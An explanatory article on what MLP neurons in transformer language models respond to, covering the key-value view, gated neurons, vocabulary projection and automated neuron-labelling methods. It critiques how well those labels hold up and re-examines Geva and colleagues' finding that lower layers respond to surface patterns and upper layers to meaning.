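# What MLP neurons respond to in the early and late layers of language models

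## MLP neurons as keys and values

Each MLP neuron in a transformer language model outputs one number at every word of a text. The number is high when the text so far fits some pattern and low or zero when it does not. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) reported in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that neurons in lower layers respond mostly to surface patterns, such as a particular last word, while neurons in upper layers respond more to topics and meanings.

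In the paper's 16-layer model, one neuron in layer 1 responds to texts that end in "substitutes". The texts that activate it most include "In German service, they were used as substitutes" and "Two weeks later, he came off the substitutes", which have little in common apart from the final word. A neuron in layer 16 responds to texts about television shows, even though they end on different words. Examples include "From the original NBC daytime version, archived" and a sentence about an episode's viewing figures.

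### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Each token position in the model has a vector, a list of d numbers. This vector starts as the token's learned embedding and passes through a stack of blocks, numbered as layers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which Geva and colleagues call a feed-forward layer. Each of the two computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual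 stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last block, the model multiplies the stream by an output embedding matrix, E, to get one score per vocabulary token. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads, and each head writes a weighted mixture of information from the streams at earlier positions into the current one. Heads differ in which earlier tokens they pick out. The MLP layer reads from and writes to only the current position's stream, using the same weights at every position. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, describes it as a network that acts on "each position separately and identically".

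At the token "archived", the television neuron's MLP layer receives only a single vector, the residual stream at that position, and the word alone doesn't suggest television. If the neuron activates, some attention layer must already have carried information about "NBC" or "daytime version" to that position. Saying that this neuron detects television shows is therefore shorthand for saying that it detects a direction in the stream that other parts of the model put there. The "substitutes" neuron depends much less on attention, since the identity of the current token is in the stream from the start. It also has only one attention layer below it, while the television neuron has sixteen.

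### Keys, values and activations

With the constant bias terms left out, Geva and colleagues write the MLP layer as

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the stream vector at one position, after a normalisation step that rescales it. K and V are matrices with one row per neuron, each row d numbers long. The function f acts on every number separately; in the model they studied it is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Row i of K is the key of neuron i, and row i of V is its value. Multiplied out, the formula becomes a sum over neurons:

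FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + … , where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The number mᵢ is the neuron's activation, which Geva and colleagues call its memory coefficient. The dot product x · kᵢ is large when x points in roughly the same direction as the key, so the key determines what the neuron responds to. The neuron adds its value, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

A layer with three neurons and a two-dimensional stream is small enough to work by hand. Let x = (1, 2).

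| Neuron | Key | x · key | Activation (ReLU) | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |

The layer's output is (3, 1) + (0, 2) = (3, 3), and adding it to the stream gives (4, 5). Neuron 3 has the largest value vector of the three but contributes nothing, because x points away from its key.

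The terms "key" and "value" come from an earlier design called a neural memory, which has the formula softmax(xKᵀ)V. An MLP layer's formula differs only in the function applied to xKᵀ. In the example above, a softmax would give the three values weights of about 0.26, 0.705 and 0.035, and the output would be roughly (0.95, 1.14). Softmax weights have to add up to one, so a better match with one key reduces the weights on the other values, and even the third value contributes a little. In an MLP layer, one neuron's activation doesn't change the others, so many neurons can be strongly active at once, or hardly any. Geva and colleagues found that between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical input. "Memory" is therefore a loose term, because a dictionary lookup returns one entry and an MLP layer returns a blend of hundreds of values.

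Researchers have a mathematical reason to study individual neurons rather than the individual numbers in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so the stream's own coordinates have no special standing. Neurons are different because the activation function f acts on each of them separately, so rotating them would change the model's behaviour. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) conclude that single neurons are more likely, though not certain, to mean something on their own.

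Keys and values also make up about two thirds of the parameters in each block of the classic design. (Attention has its own "keys" and "values", but here the terms always refer to the MLP layer.) An attention layer has four d × d matrices, or about 4d² parameters. An MLP layer usually has 4d neurons, each with a key and a value of length d, which makes 8d² parameters. With d = 1,024, the model of Geva and colleagues has about 8.4 million key and value parameters per layer and 65,536 neurons in all.

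### Gated neurons in current models

Most current models use a neuron with an extra part. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single key with two vectors and multiplied their results together. In the version called SwiGLU, a neuron adds this to the residual stream:

Swish(w_gate · x) (w_in · x) w_out

Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth function similar to ReLU, but it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The vector w_out is still the value. The vectors w_gate and w_in together act as the key, and the product of the two bracketed numbers is the activation. Because the third matrix adds parameters, Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 in the test model, to keep the parameter count the same. The gated versions still predicted missing text better. SwiGLU reached a log-perplexity of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for ReLU (lower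 is better). Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a hypothetical neuron whose two reading vectors stand for different concepts, w_gate for "a verb should come next" and w_in for the word "review". It activates strongly only where a verb is due, and its activation there depends on how much the model already favours or disfavours "review". In many neurons of the trained models they examined, though, the two reading vectors seemed to stand for the same concept despite being nearly perpendicular, a pattern they call double checking. Describing such a neuron as having a single key is still a fair approximation.

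The signs of the activations are harder to fit into the key-value picture of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron can only add its value or add nothing, but a gated neuron can also subtract it. With w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = (0, 1), the input (1, 2) gives an activation of 0.73 × 2 = 1.46, and the input (1, −2) gives −1.46. The input (−1, −2) gives −0.27 × −2 = 0.54, which is positive even though the input has a negative dot product with both reading vectors. One neuron can therefore have up to four separate patterns, one for each combination of signs of the two dot products.

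*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a tool that collects the texts that activate a neuron most strongly under each of the four sign combinations. The paper applies it to a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model. The neuron's value closely matches the word "again". On 67.7% of tokens, the gate was positive and the other factor negative, so the neuron subtracted its value. The link to "again" was clearest when both were negative, as on the token "once" before "again". This combination occurred on about 17% of tokens. Searching only for the highest activations overall, which was enough for a ReLU neuron, would have missed this link.

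The share of parameters in MLP layers has grown since 2020. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a SwiGLU model with d = 6,656 and 52 layers of 19,968 neurons each, or over a million neurons in total. Each neuron has three weight vectors, and together these contain about 20.7 billion parameters, 82% of the 25.16 billion in the model's blocks. Part of the reason is that its attention layers use fewer parameters by having 32 query heads share two sets of keys and values. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 114.71 billion MLP parameters out of 116.83 billion for the larger model, and 0.96 billion for attention. That model is a mixture of experts, in which each block holds 128 separate small MLPs and a learned router picks four of them for each token. Most of its neurons are therefore unused at any given position, even if their keys would have matched the input.

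### Reading a value as a list of tokens

A value is a list of d numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at it what it does. Vocabulary projection makes it legible by treating it as if it were the final residual stream:

p = softmax(v · E)

The product v · E holds one score for each token in the vocabulary. When the neuron's activation is positive, it makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely. The architecture provides some justification for multiplying v by E. The final stream is a sum, and multiplying a sum by E is the same as multiplying each term by E and adding the results. Each component of the model therefore contributes directly to the final scores, setting aside the last normalisation, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. For a neuron with activation m, that contribution is m(v · E).

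Neuron 1 in the table has the value (3, 1). Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, whose columns in E are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "fish". The scores are then 3, 1 and −4, and the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. If the activation is 2, the scores double and the probability of "cat" rises to 0.98. Changing the size of a positive activation changes the probabilities but not the order of the tokens, which is why Geva and colleagues relied on the ranking. Gated neurons can also have negative activations, which reverse the order. An activation of −1 turns the scores into −3, −1 and 4, which puts "fish" first, so both ends of the ranking are worth reading.

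The method's main assumption is that a value written in layer 1 uses the same representation as the final residual stream, which Geva and colleagues themselves called naive. Later layers can respond to what an early neuron writes, and these indirect effects may matter far more than the neuron's direct effect on the output. An early neuron may therefore do something specific for later layers even if its value projects to a seemingly random set of tokens. A single value also doesn't usually determine its layer's output. In every layer of their model, the top token of the layer's summed output matched no single neuron's top token in at least about 68% of examples.

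Researchers apply the same multiplication to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict if the remaining layers were skipped. This technique is called the logit lens.

### When a neuron is not a feature

A neuron can have several meanings even though it has only one key and one value. Ferrando and colleagues note that some neurons correspond to a single recognisable property of the text, called a feature, but most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated patterns.

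A leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. The features can then interfere with one another. A plane has only two perpendicular directions, for example, so if three features share it at 120 degrees to one another, reading off one also picks up half the strength of the others with the sign reversed. This interference does little harm if the features seldom occur together, and toy models did develop superposition when features were rare in the training data. The residual stream similarly has too few dimensions to give every neuron's output its own perpendicular direction. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

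Probes and sparse autoencoders are two tools for finding features without assuming that each feature has its own neuron. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they encode some property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. High accuracy shows that the information is present, though the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is an added network that learns to reconstruct the model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a much larger set. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once.

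A sparse autoencoder of this kind has the same form as an MLP layer, with one set of vectors to detect features and another to write them out. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked whether adding one is worthwhile. They scored the ordinary neurons of several models, including the gated ones in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, on benchmarks designed for sparse autoencoders, and the scores were similar to those of the autoencoders. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, probes using a few neurons reached an accuracy of 0.876, compared with 0.879 for probes using a few autoencoder features.

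That tie is weak evidence, since a version of Llama with random weights scored 0.837 on the same test. Their manual check is more persuasive: people found units that stood for concepts about as easily among the neurons as among the autoencoder's features. Earlier work on one-layer models, summarised by Ferrando and colleagues, had found autoencoder features clearly easier to interpret. The disagreement is not settled, but the newer results make it hard to dismiss single neurons as a unit of study, even in models with gated neurons.

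## How a neuron is labelled from the inputs that activate it most

A key is only a list of numbers, so researchers find out what a neuron responds to by running the model on a lot of text and seeing where the neuron is most active. Studies differ in the details, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. Run the model on a corpus, preferably its own training data or something similar.
2. Record the neuron's activation at every token position.
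3. Rank the positions and keep the highest, usually between 10 and 50 of them, each with the text that leads up to it.
4. Look for something these texts share.
5. Write it down as a label, such as "ends with the word 'press'".
6. Use the label to predict the neuron's activation on new text, and compare the predictions with the real activations.

Geva and colleagues followed the first five steps. They used their model's training data, WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They split it into sentences and used every prefix of each sentence as an example, so "I love dogs" gives "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most. A pattern counted if it appeared in at least three of the 25. The student described each pattern, classified it as shallow or semantic, and marked the prefixes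 that contained it. One prefix could contain several patterns, and only one student looked at each neuron.

### The "press" neuron

Geva and colleagues printed all 25 prefixes for one neuron, number 895 in layer 5. The student found a shallow pattern, ending with the word "press", and a semantic one, a connection to the press or news.

| Patterns marked | Prefixes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with "press" only | 18 | "It requires players to press"; "At the post-match press" |
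| Both | 3 | "Groening told the press"; "The company receives bad press" |
| News only | 1 | "Hard to go back to the game after that news" |
| Neither | 3 | "Leto switched" |

The word "press" has several meanings in these prefixes. Players press buttons, a wrestler performs a "Gorilla press", and people talk to the press. Since the neuron responds to all of them, the word itself is a better label than any one of its meanings, although it doesn't explain the prefix that ends in "news".

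The student's counts are less reliable than the label. The student gave the news label to "Groening told the press" but not to a prefix about a games company's staff who "told gaming press" something. Seven of the 18 prefixes in the first row seem to refer to journalists or press conferences, and including them would raise the semantic count from 4 to 11. Two of the three unexplained prefixes end in "switched", but a pattern needs at least three prefixes.

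Eleven of the 25 prefixes also mention a game or a player, which the student didn't list. The neuron may respond to games, or articles about games may just use the word "press" a lot. Rereading the same 25 prefixes can't show which explanation is right, so step 6 uses new sentences, some about games without the word "press" and some with "press" but no games.

### Writing and scoring labels automatically

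Labelling all 65,536 neurons of that model by hand would mean reading 1.6 million prefixes. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the reading to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They labelled every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a process with three steps:

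- **Explain.** GPT-2 XL processes 50,000 texts. For each neuron, GPT-4 sees the 20 texts with the highest activations, with the activation at every token, and writes a short explanation.
- **Simulate.** Another copy of GPT-4 sees only the explanation and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
- **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

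Suppose a neuron's real activations on the five words "She decides not to press" are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 8, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 from the label "the word 'press'". The correlation between the real and predicted activations is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, even though the label doesn't account for the weak activation on "to".

Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, which they used less because it takes a lot of compute. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. The score is 1 if nothing changes, and 0 if the probabilities change as much as they would with the neuron's average activation in place of the real ones. They found correlation to be a reasonable substitute for this test.

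Most explanations scored poorly. In a summary under the same title, OpenAI counted more than 1,000 neurons out of 307,200 with a score of at least 0.8, and called most of them not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fall with depth. The average was already only 0.147 in layer 10 of a 48-layer model, on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. Scores were also much lower when the model being explained was larger.

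*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) replaces the written explanation with a graph of tokens. For each top example, its program starts from the token with the highest activation and adds the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reaches half its full value. It then blanks out each remaining token to see which ones affect the activation. A small language model, DistilBERT, suggests substitutes for those tokens, and the program keeps any substitute that preserves more than half the activation. It merges the resulting sequences into one graph, which predicts that the neuron will activate wherever a text matches one of the graph's paths.

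Each graph was built from ten top examples and tested on ten others, in a six-layer model. The graphs were scored by F1, which is high only if both precision (the share of predicted activations that were real) and recall (the share of real activations that the graph predicted) are high. The average F1 fell steadily with depth, from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. The graphs still beat a simple table of previously activating tokens, whose average F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.27. The model had an activation function designed to give neurons single meanings, so the graphs might do worse on an ordinary model.

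Rule-based tests need no language model to write or judge the label. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, wrote several hundred yes-or-no tests for tokens. Some check the token's form, such as whether it contains a digit or is all capitals. Others use spaCy, a program that identifies parts of speech and other grammatical properties. For each neuron and test, the authors computed how much of the variance in activation the test explains:

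variance explained = 1 − [(1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

Here v is the neuron's activation, y is 1 on tokens that pass the test and 0 on the rest, β is the share of tokens that pass, and σ² is the variance. The part in square brackets is the variance within the two groups. If the test separates high activations from low ones cleanly, this variance is small and the result is close to 1.

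For example, a neuron might have activations of 8 and 10 on two occurrences of "press" and 0 on eight other tokens, giving a total variance of 13.16. The test "is the word 'press'" leaves a variance of 1 among the "press" tokens and 0 among the rest. The "press" tokens are a fifth of the total, so the average variance within the groups is 0.2, and the test explains 1 − 0.2/13.16 = 98% of the variance. A worse test, "is about news", might accept the "press" with activation 10 and a "newspaper" with activation 0, but reject the other "press". With these two errors, it explains only 19%.

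The formula uses every token, including those with weak or no activation, and applies the same standard in every layer, but it can only confirm patterns that someone has written a test for. Gurnee and colleagues found topics much harder to test for than grammar or spelling, so they instead used the source of each document, such as medical abstracts, and topics from a statistical model. They say many interpretable neurons remained uncategorised.

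### Weak activations

The top examples are a tiny and unusual sample. In the model Geva and colleagues studied, at least 10% of a layer's neurons are active on a typical input, so an average neuron must be active on at least about ten million positions in the corpus. The students saw only 25 of these, and a label might describe those correctly but be wrong about most of the others.

Bills and colleagues scored labels on random texts, but found that these seldom contain a strong activation, so they also used a mixture of random and top-activating texts. Atkinson and Feucht report that the scores were more encouraging on the mixture. This would make sense if the labels describe a neuron's strong activations better than its ordinary behaviour.

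One remedy is to sample inputs from the neuron's whole range of activations. Gerstner and Schütze mention that OpenAI's Transformer Debugger shows examples from several ranges, such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50% of activations. One label may still not cover all these examples. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of labelling methods, that a neuron might represent different concepts at different strengths of activation.

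### Labels that change with the corpus

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, labelled the same unit using several collections of text, and the labels were unrelated. BERT is a 2018 model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of from left to right. Among questions from Quora, the ones that most activated unit 221 of its last layer were about the meaning of a song. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In novels, the top sentences were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

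Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a unit, the top sentences for a random direction in the model's vector space, or random sentences. The annotators didn't know whether a set contained top or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four corpora, a unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

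The proposed explanation is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, distinct enough that a simple classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another, whether or not the direction means anything across all text.

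These units are coordinates of the output vector of BERT's last layer, not MLP neurons. The coordinates of a residual stream have no special status compared with other directions, so it is less surprising that random directions looked just as meaningful. MLP neurons may do better on the same test, but they read from vectors with this kind of geometry, so they probably have the same problem to some extent.

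Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing labels on several datasets. For a model trained on much of the web, a label based on a single source of text may describe the neuron's behaviour only on that source. Testing on several datasets matters less for the model that Geva and colleagues studied, which was trained only on Wikipedia.

A neuron's label can also depend on the model that writes it. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of neurons and other model features, lists two labels for one neuron in GPT-2 Small. GPT-4 Turbo described the neuron as responding to names of people or places, while GPT-5, using the same method, described it as responding to a particular basketball player and to repeated numerals. Neither label has a score, so the page doesn't show which is more accurate.

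### Vague labels for neurons with several meanings

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated patterns, so it has no single correct label. A labeller that has to give one tends to name just one of the patterns or choose a phrase vague enough to cover them all. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues. One neuron's label is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might mean pizza toppings or all Italian food. Another is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether question marks count.

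A graph can show a neuron's different patterns separately. One neuron that Foote and colleagues examined has a graph in three disconnected pieces, for a Dutch phrase, an English phrase ("a fun, over the top") and a Swedish phrase. Instead of single neurons, Bills and colleagues looked for directions in layer 10, each a combination of neurons, that GPT-4 could explain well. The average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718, though the search is designed to find directions that suit GPT-4.

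Newer methods give each neuron several written labels. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to write broad explanations of the top examples and then split them into single conditions. A clustering program groups similar conditions and picks one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each chosen condition in up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the version that best predicts the neuron's activations. Rewriting raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10.

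| Model | Layers | Score in each layer | Labels per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5, 10, 20, 31 | 0.51, 0.39, 0.52, 0.41 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 0.66, 0.62, 0.62, 0.55 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 0.59, 0.57, 0.56, 0.57 | 2.3–2.4 |

The scores aren't comparable with those for GPT-2 XL, because the models, the simulator and the choice of neurons all differ. Liu and colleagues took the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may not be typical.

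Several labels for one neuron don't always describe several meanings. For one neuron in layer 5 of Llama, an earlier single-label method produced the label "names of certain US cities, often near a mention of a university", with examples such as Corvallis, Rolla and Stillwater. NeuronScope gives the same neuron three labels: the token "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution or event, and the name of any town in the world. Each label includes the one before it, so they look more like three guesses at how broad one pattern is than like three patterns, and the single label seems at least as good.

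### Precision, recall and causal tests

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the best labels from Bills and colleagues were accurate. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron activated in response. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them.

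Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so about a third of the phrases that fit a label did not activate its neuron, and half of the strings that activated the neuron did not fit the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in one test sentence. Another, labelled for colour words, responded in a sentence about violet and pink but not in one about magenta. The test was demanding because it counted any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues had aimed to describe only strong activations. But the labels did contain some information, since their F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when labels and neurons were paired at random.

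Labels with such errors can still score highly because each score is based on few texts. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. The score came from only ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%, so the wrong label will almost always get a perfect score. Among the 300 neurons, the score and F1 had a correlation of −0.1, so for scores above 0.8, a higher score did not indicate a more accurate label.

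An accurate label might still describe something the model doesn't use. To test this, Huang and colleagues copied activations from one text to another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tried this on groups of neurons with labels for numbers, verbs, times and places, using tasks such as naming a country's capital or changing a verb's tense.

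On most tasks, changing neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had no more effect on the model's answers than changing neurons chosen at random, though neurons with number labels did somewhat better. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words worked much better than either, so the model did have neurons that mattered, but the labels were a poor guide to them. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. That is still hundreds of neurons, and changing a single one did not alter the model's answer in the expected way on any task tested. Part of the failure may therefore lie with the assumption that one neuron represents a whole concept, which better labels wouldn't fix.

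### Effects on the output

Every method so far labels a neuron by its inputs, which leaves out its value and therefore what it contributes to the model's prediction. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the model more likely to start the next word with a capital letter, or keep count of sentences. The neuron would have the same top examples and the same label in either case.

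A label can also describe a neuron's effect on the output. Researchers can test such a label by artificially activating the neuron and checking whether the next-token probabilities change as the label describes. Feldhus and Kopf consider this kind of test the most rigorous. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) used it alongside tests on inputs, and also asked people to judge whether a feature's effect on the output matched its description.

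These tests are easiest to interpret in late layers, where a neuron's value affects the final scores almost directly. An early neuron mostly affects them through the layers above it, so the effect of switching it on may be impossible to predict from any short label.

### Four sets of examples for a gated neuron

A gated neuron can have a separate pattern for each combination of signs of its two dot products, so a single ranking of activations isn't enough to label it. Gerstner and Schütze's tool, GLUScope, keeps 16 examples for each of the four combinations. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of its training data, which took roughly five days on one GPU.

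The last-layer neuron whose value matches "again" shows why this is necessary. Both of its reading vectors point roughly away from "again". They are also similar to each other, so Gerstner and Schütze expected the two dot products to have the same sign most of the time, but the signs differed on more than two thirds of tokens.

| Gate | Other factor | Effect on "again" | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
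| + | + | raises it | No clear pattern |
| + | − | lowers it | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later" |
| − | + | lowers it | No clear pattern |
| − | − | raises it | The next word is "again", or could be |

The reading vectors point away from "again", so both dot products are negative when the residual stream already points towards that word. The neuron then adds its value and strengthens a prediction that earlier layers made.

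An ordinary ranking would miss this because Swish never falls below about −0.28. A negative gate can therefore multiply the other factor by at most 0.28 in magnitude, while a gate of 3 multiplies it by 2.86. The neuron's activations ranged from −5.12 to 3.48 but never exceeded 1.58 when both factors were negative, and reaching 1.58 required the second dot product to be about −5.7 or lower. A researcher who saw only the highest activations, all from the first row, would probably conclude that the neuron is uninterpretable.

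This is one neuron, and the researchers already knew from its value that they should look for "again". It is still unknown how many gated neurons have their clearest pattern among their weaker activations. But labels for Llama, Gemma or Qwen neurons that are based only on the highest activations could miss such patterns.

### Could the method create a difference between layers?

Most of these failures would matter little to a comparison of layers if they affected every layer equally. Some of them probably don't.

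A shared topic takes more reading to notice than a shared final word. In the "press" example, the student marked every prefix that ended in the word but missed most of the ones about journalists. If that is typical, annotators will undercount semantic patterns in neurons that also respond to a shallow one.

When the inputs share no word, an annotator may still find a pattern that arose by chance. Geva and colleagues required a pattern to appear in at least three of 25 prefixes because this would be unlikely in random sentences. It is unlikely for most final words. If a word ends one prefix in a thousand, the chance that three or more of 25 random prefixes end in it is about two in a million. But broad topics can easily recur by chance. If a tenth of the corpus is about sport, at least three of 25 random sentences will be about sport 46% of the time. Annotators in the BERT study also found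 patterns in random sets. Both found one in 14% of the sets, and only one did in another 38%, so a single annotator would have reported a pattern in about a third. Geva and colleagues used a single annotator for each neuron and had no random sets for comparison.

Together, these two biases would make neurons whose top inputs share a final word look more purely shallow than they are, and make other neurons look more semantic. Neither bias can produce the shared words, so they are more likely to exaggerate a difference between layers than to create one.

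Automated methods have their own biases. Neuron to Graph matches exact tokens, so a neuron that responds to a topic through many different words gets a low score even if a simple label would describe it. Its falling F1 therefore shows that lists of tokens describe later neurons less well, but not that those neurons are harder to understand. The rule-based tests are also biased towards form. Feldhus and Kopf leave for future work the question of whether language models, too, are biased towards simple labels such as city names and miss abstract ones. NeuronScope allows any sentence as a label and several labels per neuron, and its scores decline clearly with depth only in Gemma. Qwen's scores are nearly flat, and Llama's are highest in layer 20.

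Tests that don't use labels avoid these problems. Geva and colleagues removed the first token, the last token or a random one from top examples and measured how the activation changed, which shows how much a neuron depends on the final word. Foote and colleagues gradually cut away the earlier text for 100 neurons in each layer and found that neurons in later layers needed much more of that text to stay active. This is good evidence of a real change with depth, at least in their small model.

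However, a neuron that needs more context does not necessarily respond to meaning. One neuron in layer 4 of their model depends on the words "category: reptiles" and on "idae", the ending of family names such as Gekkonidae, appearing any number of tokens earlier. An annotator could reasonably call that pattern shallow, because the tokens are fixed, or semantic, because the texts are all about reptiles.

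## The experiment that found shallow patterns in lower layers and semantic ones in upper layers

To compare layers, Geva and colleagues picked 160 neurons at random from a 247-million-parameter model, ten from each of its 16 layers. Graduate students read 25 prefixes for each neuron, 4,000 in all. They called a pattern shallow if the prefixes shared wording, such as a recurring n-gram, and semantic if the prefixes shared a topic.

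### Results by layer

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, 65% to 80% of the prefixes, or about 16 to 20 out of 25, contained at least one pattern. The "press" neuron in layer 5 is more regular than most, since two patterns cover 22 of its prefixes.

Shallow patterns, often a shared last word, dominated layers 1 to 9. Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where the prefixes came from similar contexts but had no obvious wording in common.

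These results are based on counts of prefixes, not neurons. The student found one shallow pattern and one semantic pattern for the "press" neuron, but the neuron adds 18 prefixes to its layer's shallow total, one to the semantic total and three to the total for both. A layer made up of such neurons would look mostly shallow, although every neuron in it would also have a semantic pattern.

Ten neurons per layer are also too few to show exactly where the change happens. If half of a layer's neurons were mainly semantic, a random sample of ten would contain three or fewer of them, or seven or more, about 34% of the time. The real crossover could easily be a few layers away from layer 10. The overall contrast is more reliable because it compares 90 neurons in the lower nine layers with 70 in the upper seven.

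### Neurons that fit both labels or neither

Some of the neurons that Geva and colleagues printed as examples are harder to classify than the "substitutes" and television neurons:

| Layer | Pattern | Student's label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | Shallow and semantic | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
| 10 | A "part of" relation | Semantic | "He was also a part of the Indian delegation" |
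| 13 | A time range at the end | Semantic | "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |

The layer 6 neuron has both labels because its prefixes share a last word and a subject. It seems more selective than the "press" neuron, which responds to "press" in any sense, but its prefixes may share a subject only because most bases mentioned in an encyclopedia are military. Testing the neuron on "The runner stole two bases" and "The soldiers returned to their barracks" could help to settle this. Neither sentence should activate it strongly if it responds only to the word and subject together, but the baseball sentence should if the word is enough.

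The layer 10 neuron is a better example of a purely semantic pattern. Its other prefixes describe someone as "one of the team" and a film as "among the top ten", so they express the same relation in different words.

The classification of the time-range neuron as semantic is more doubtful. Its prefixes all contain a clock time followed by a number or a word such as "until" or "to", and a simple text search could probably find most of them. Another student might have called this pattern shallow. Only one student examined each neuron, so we can't tell how often two students would have disagreed.

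Grammar and patterns of repetition also don't clearly fit either label, "shallow" or "semantic." Foote and colleagues found a neuron that responds to many unrelated tokens as long as they belong to a repeated sequence, such as "ab" appearing for the second time. The texts that activate it need not share any words or topic.

### Removing one token

Geva and colleagues ran another test that needed no students. They sampled 100 neurons per layer, 1,600 in total, and took the top 50 prefixes for each. From every prefix they removed the first token, the last token or a random one, and measured the relative change in the neuron's activation:

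relative change = (new activation − old activation) / old activation

An activation that falls from 8 to 2 has changed by −75%.

Removing "In" from the prefix "In German service, they were used as substitutes" should leave the "substitutes" neuron active, because the last word is unchanged. Removing "substitutes" should make the activation drop sharply, because the text then ends in "as". Removing the last word from "From the original NBC daytime version, archived" should affect a television neuron less, because the remaining words still suggest television.

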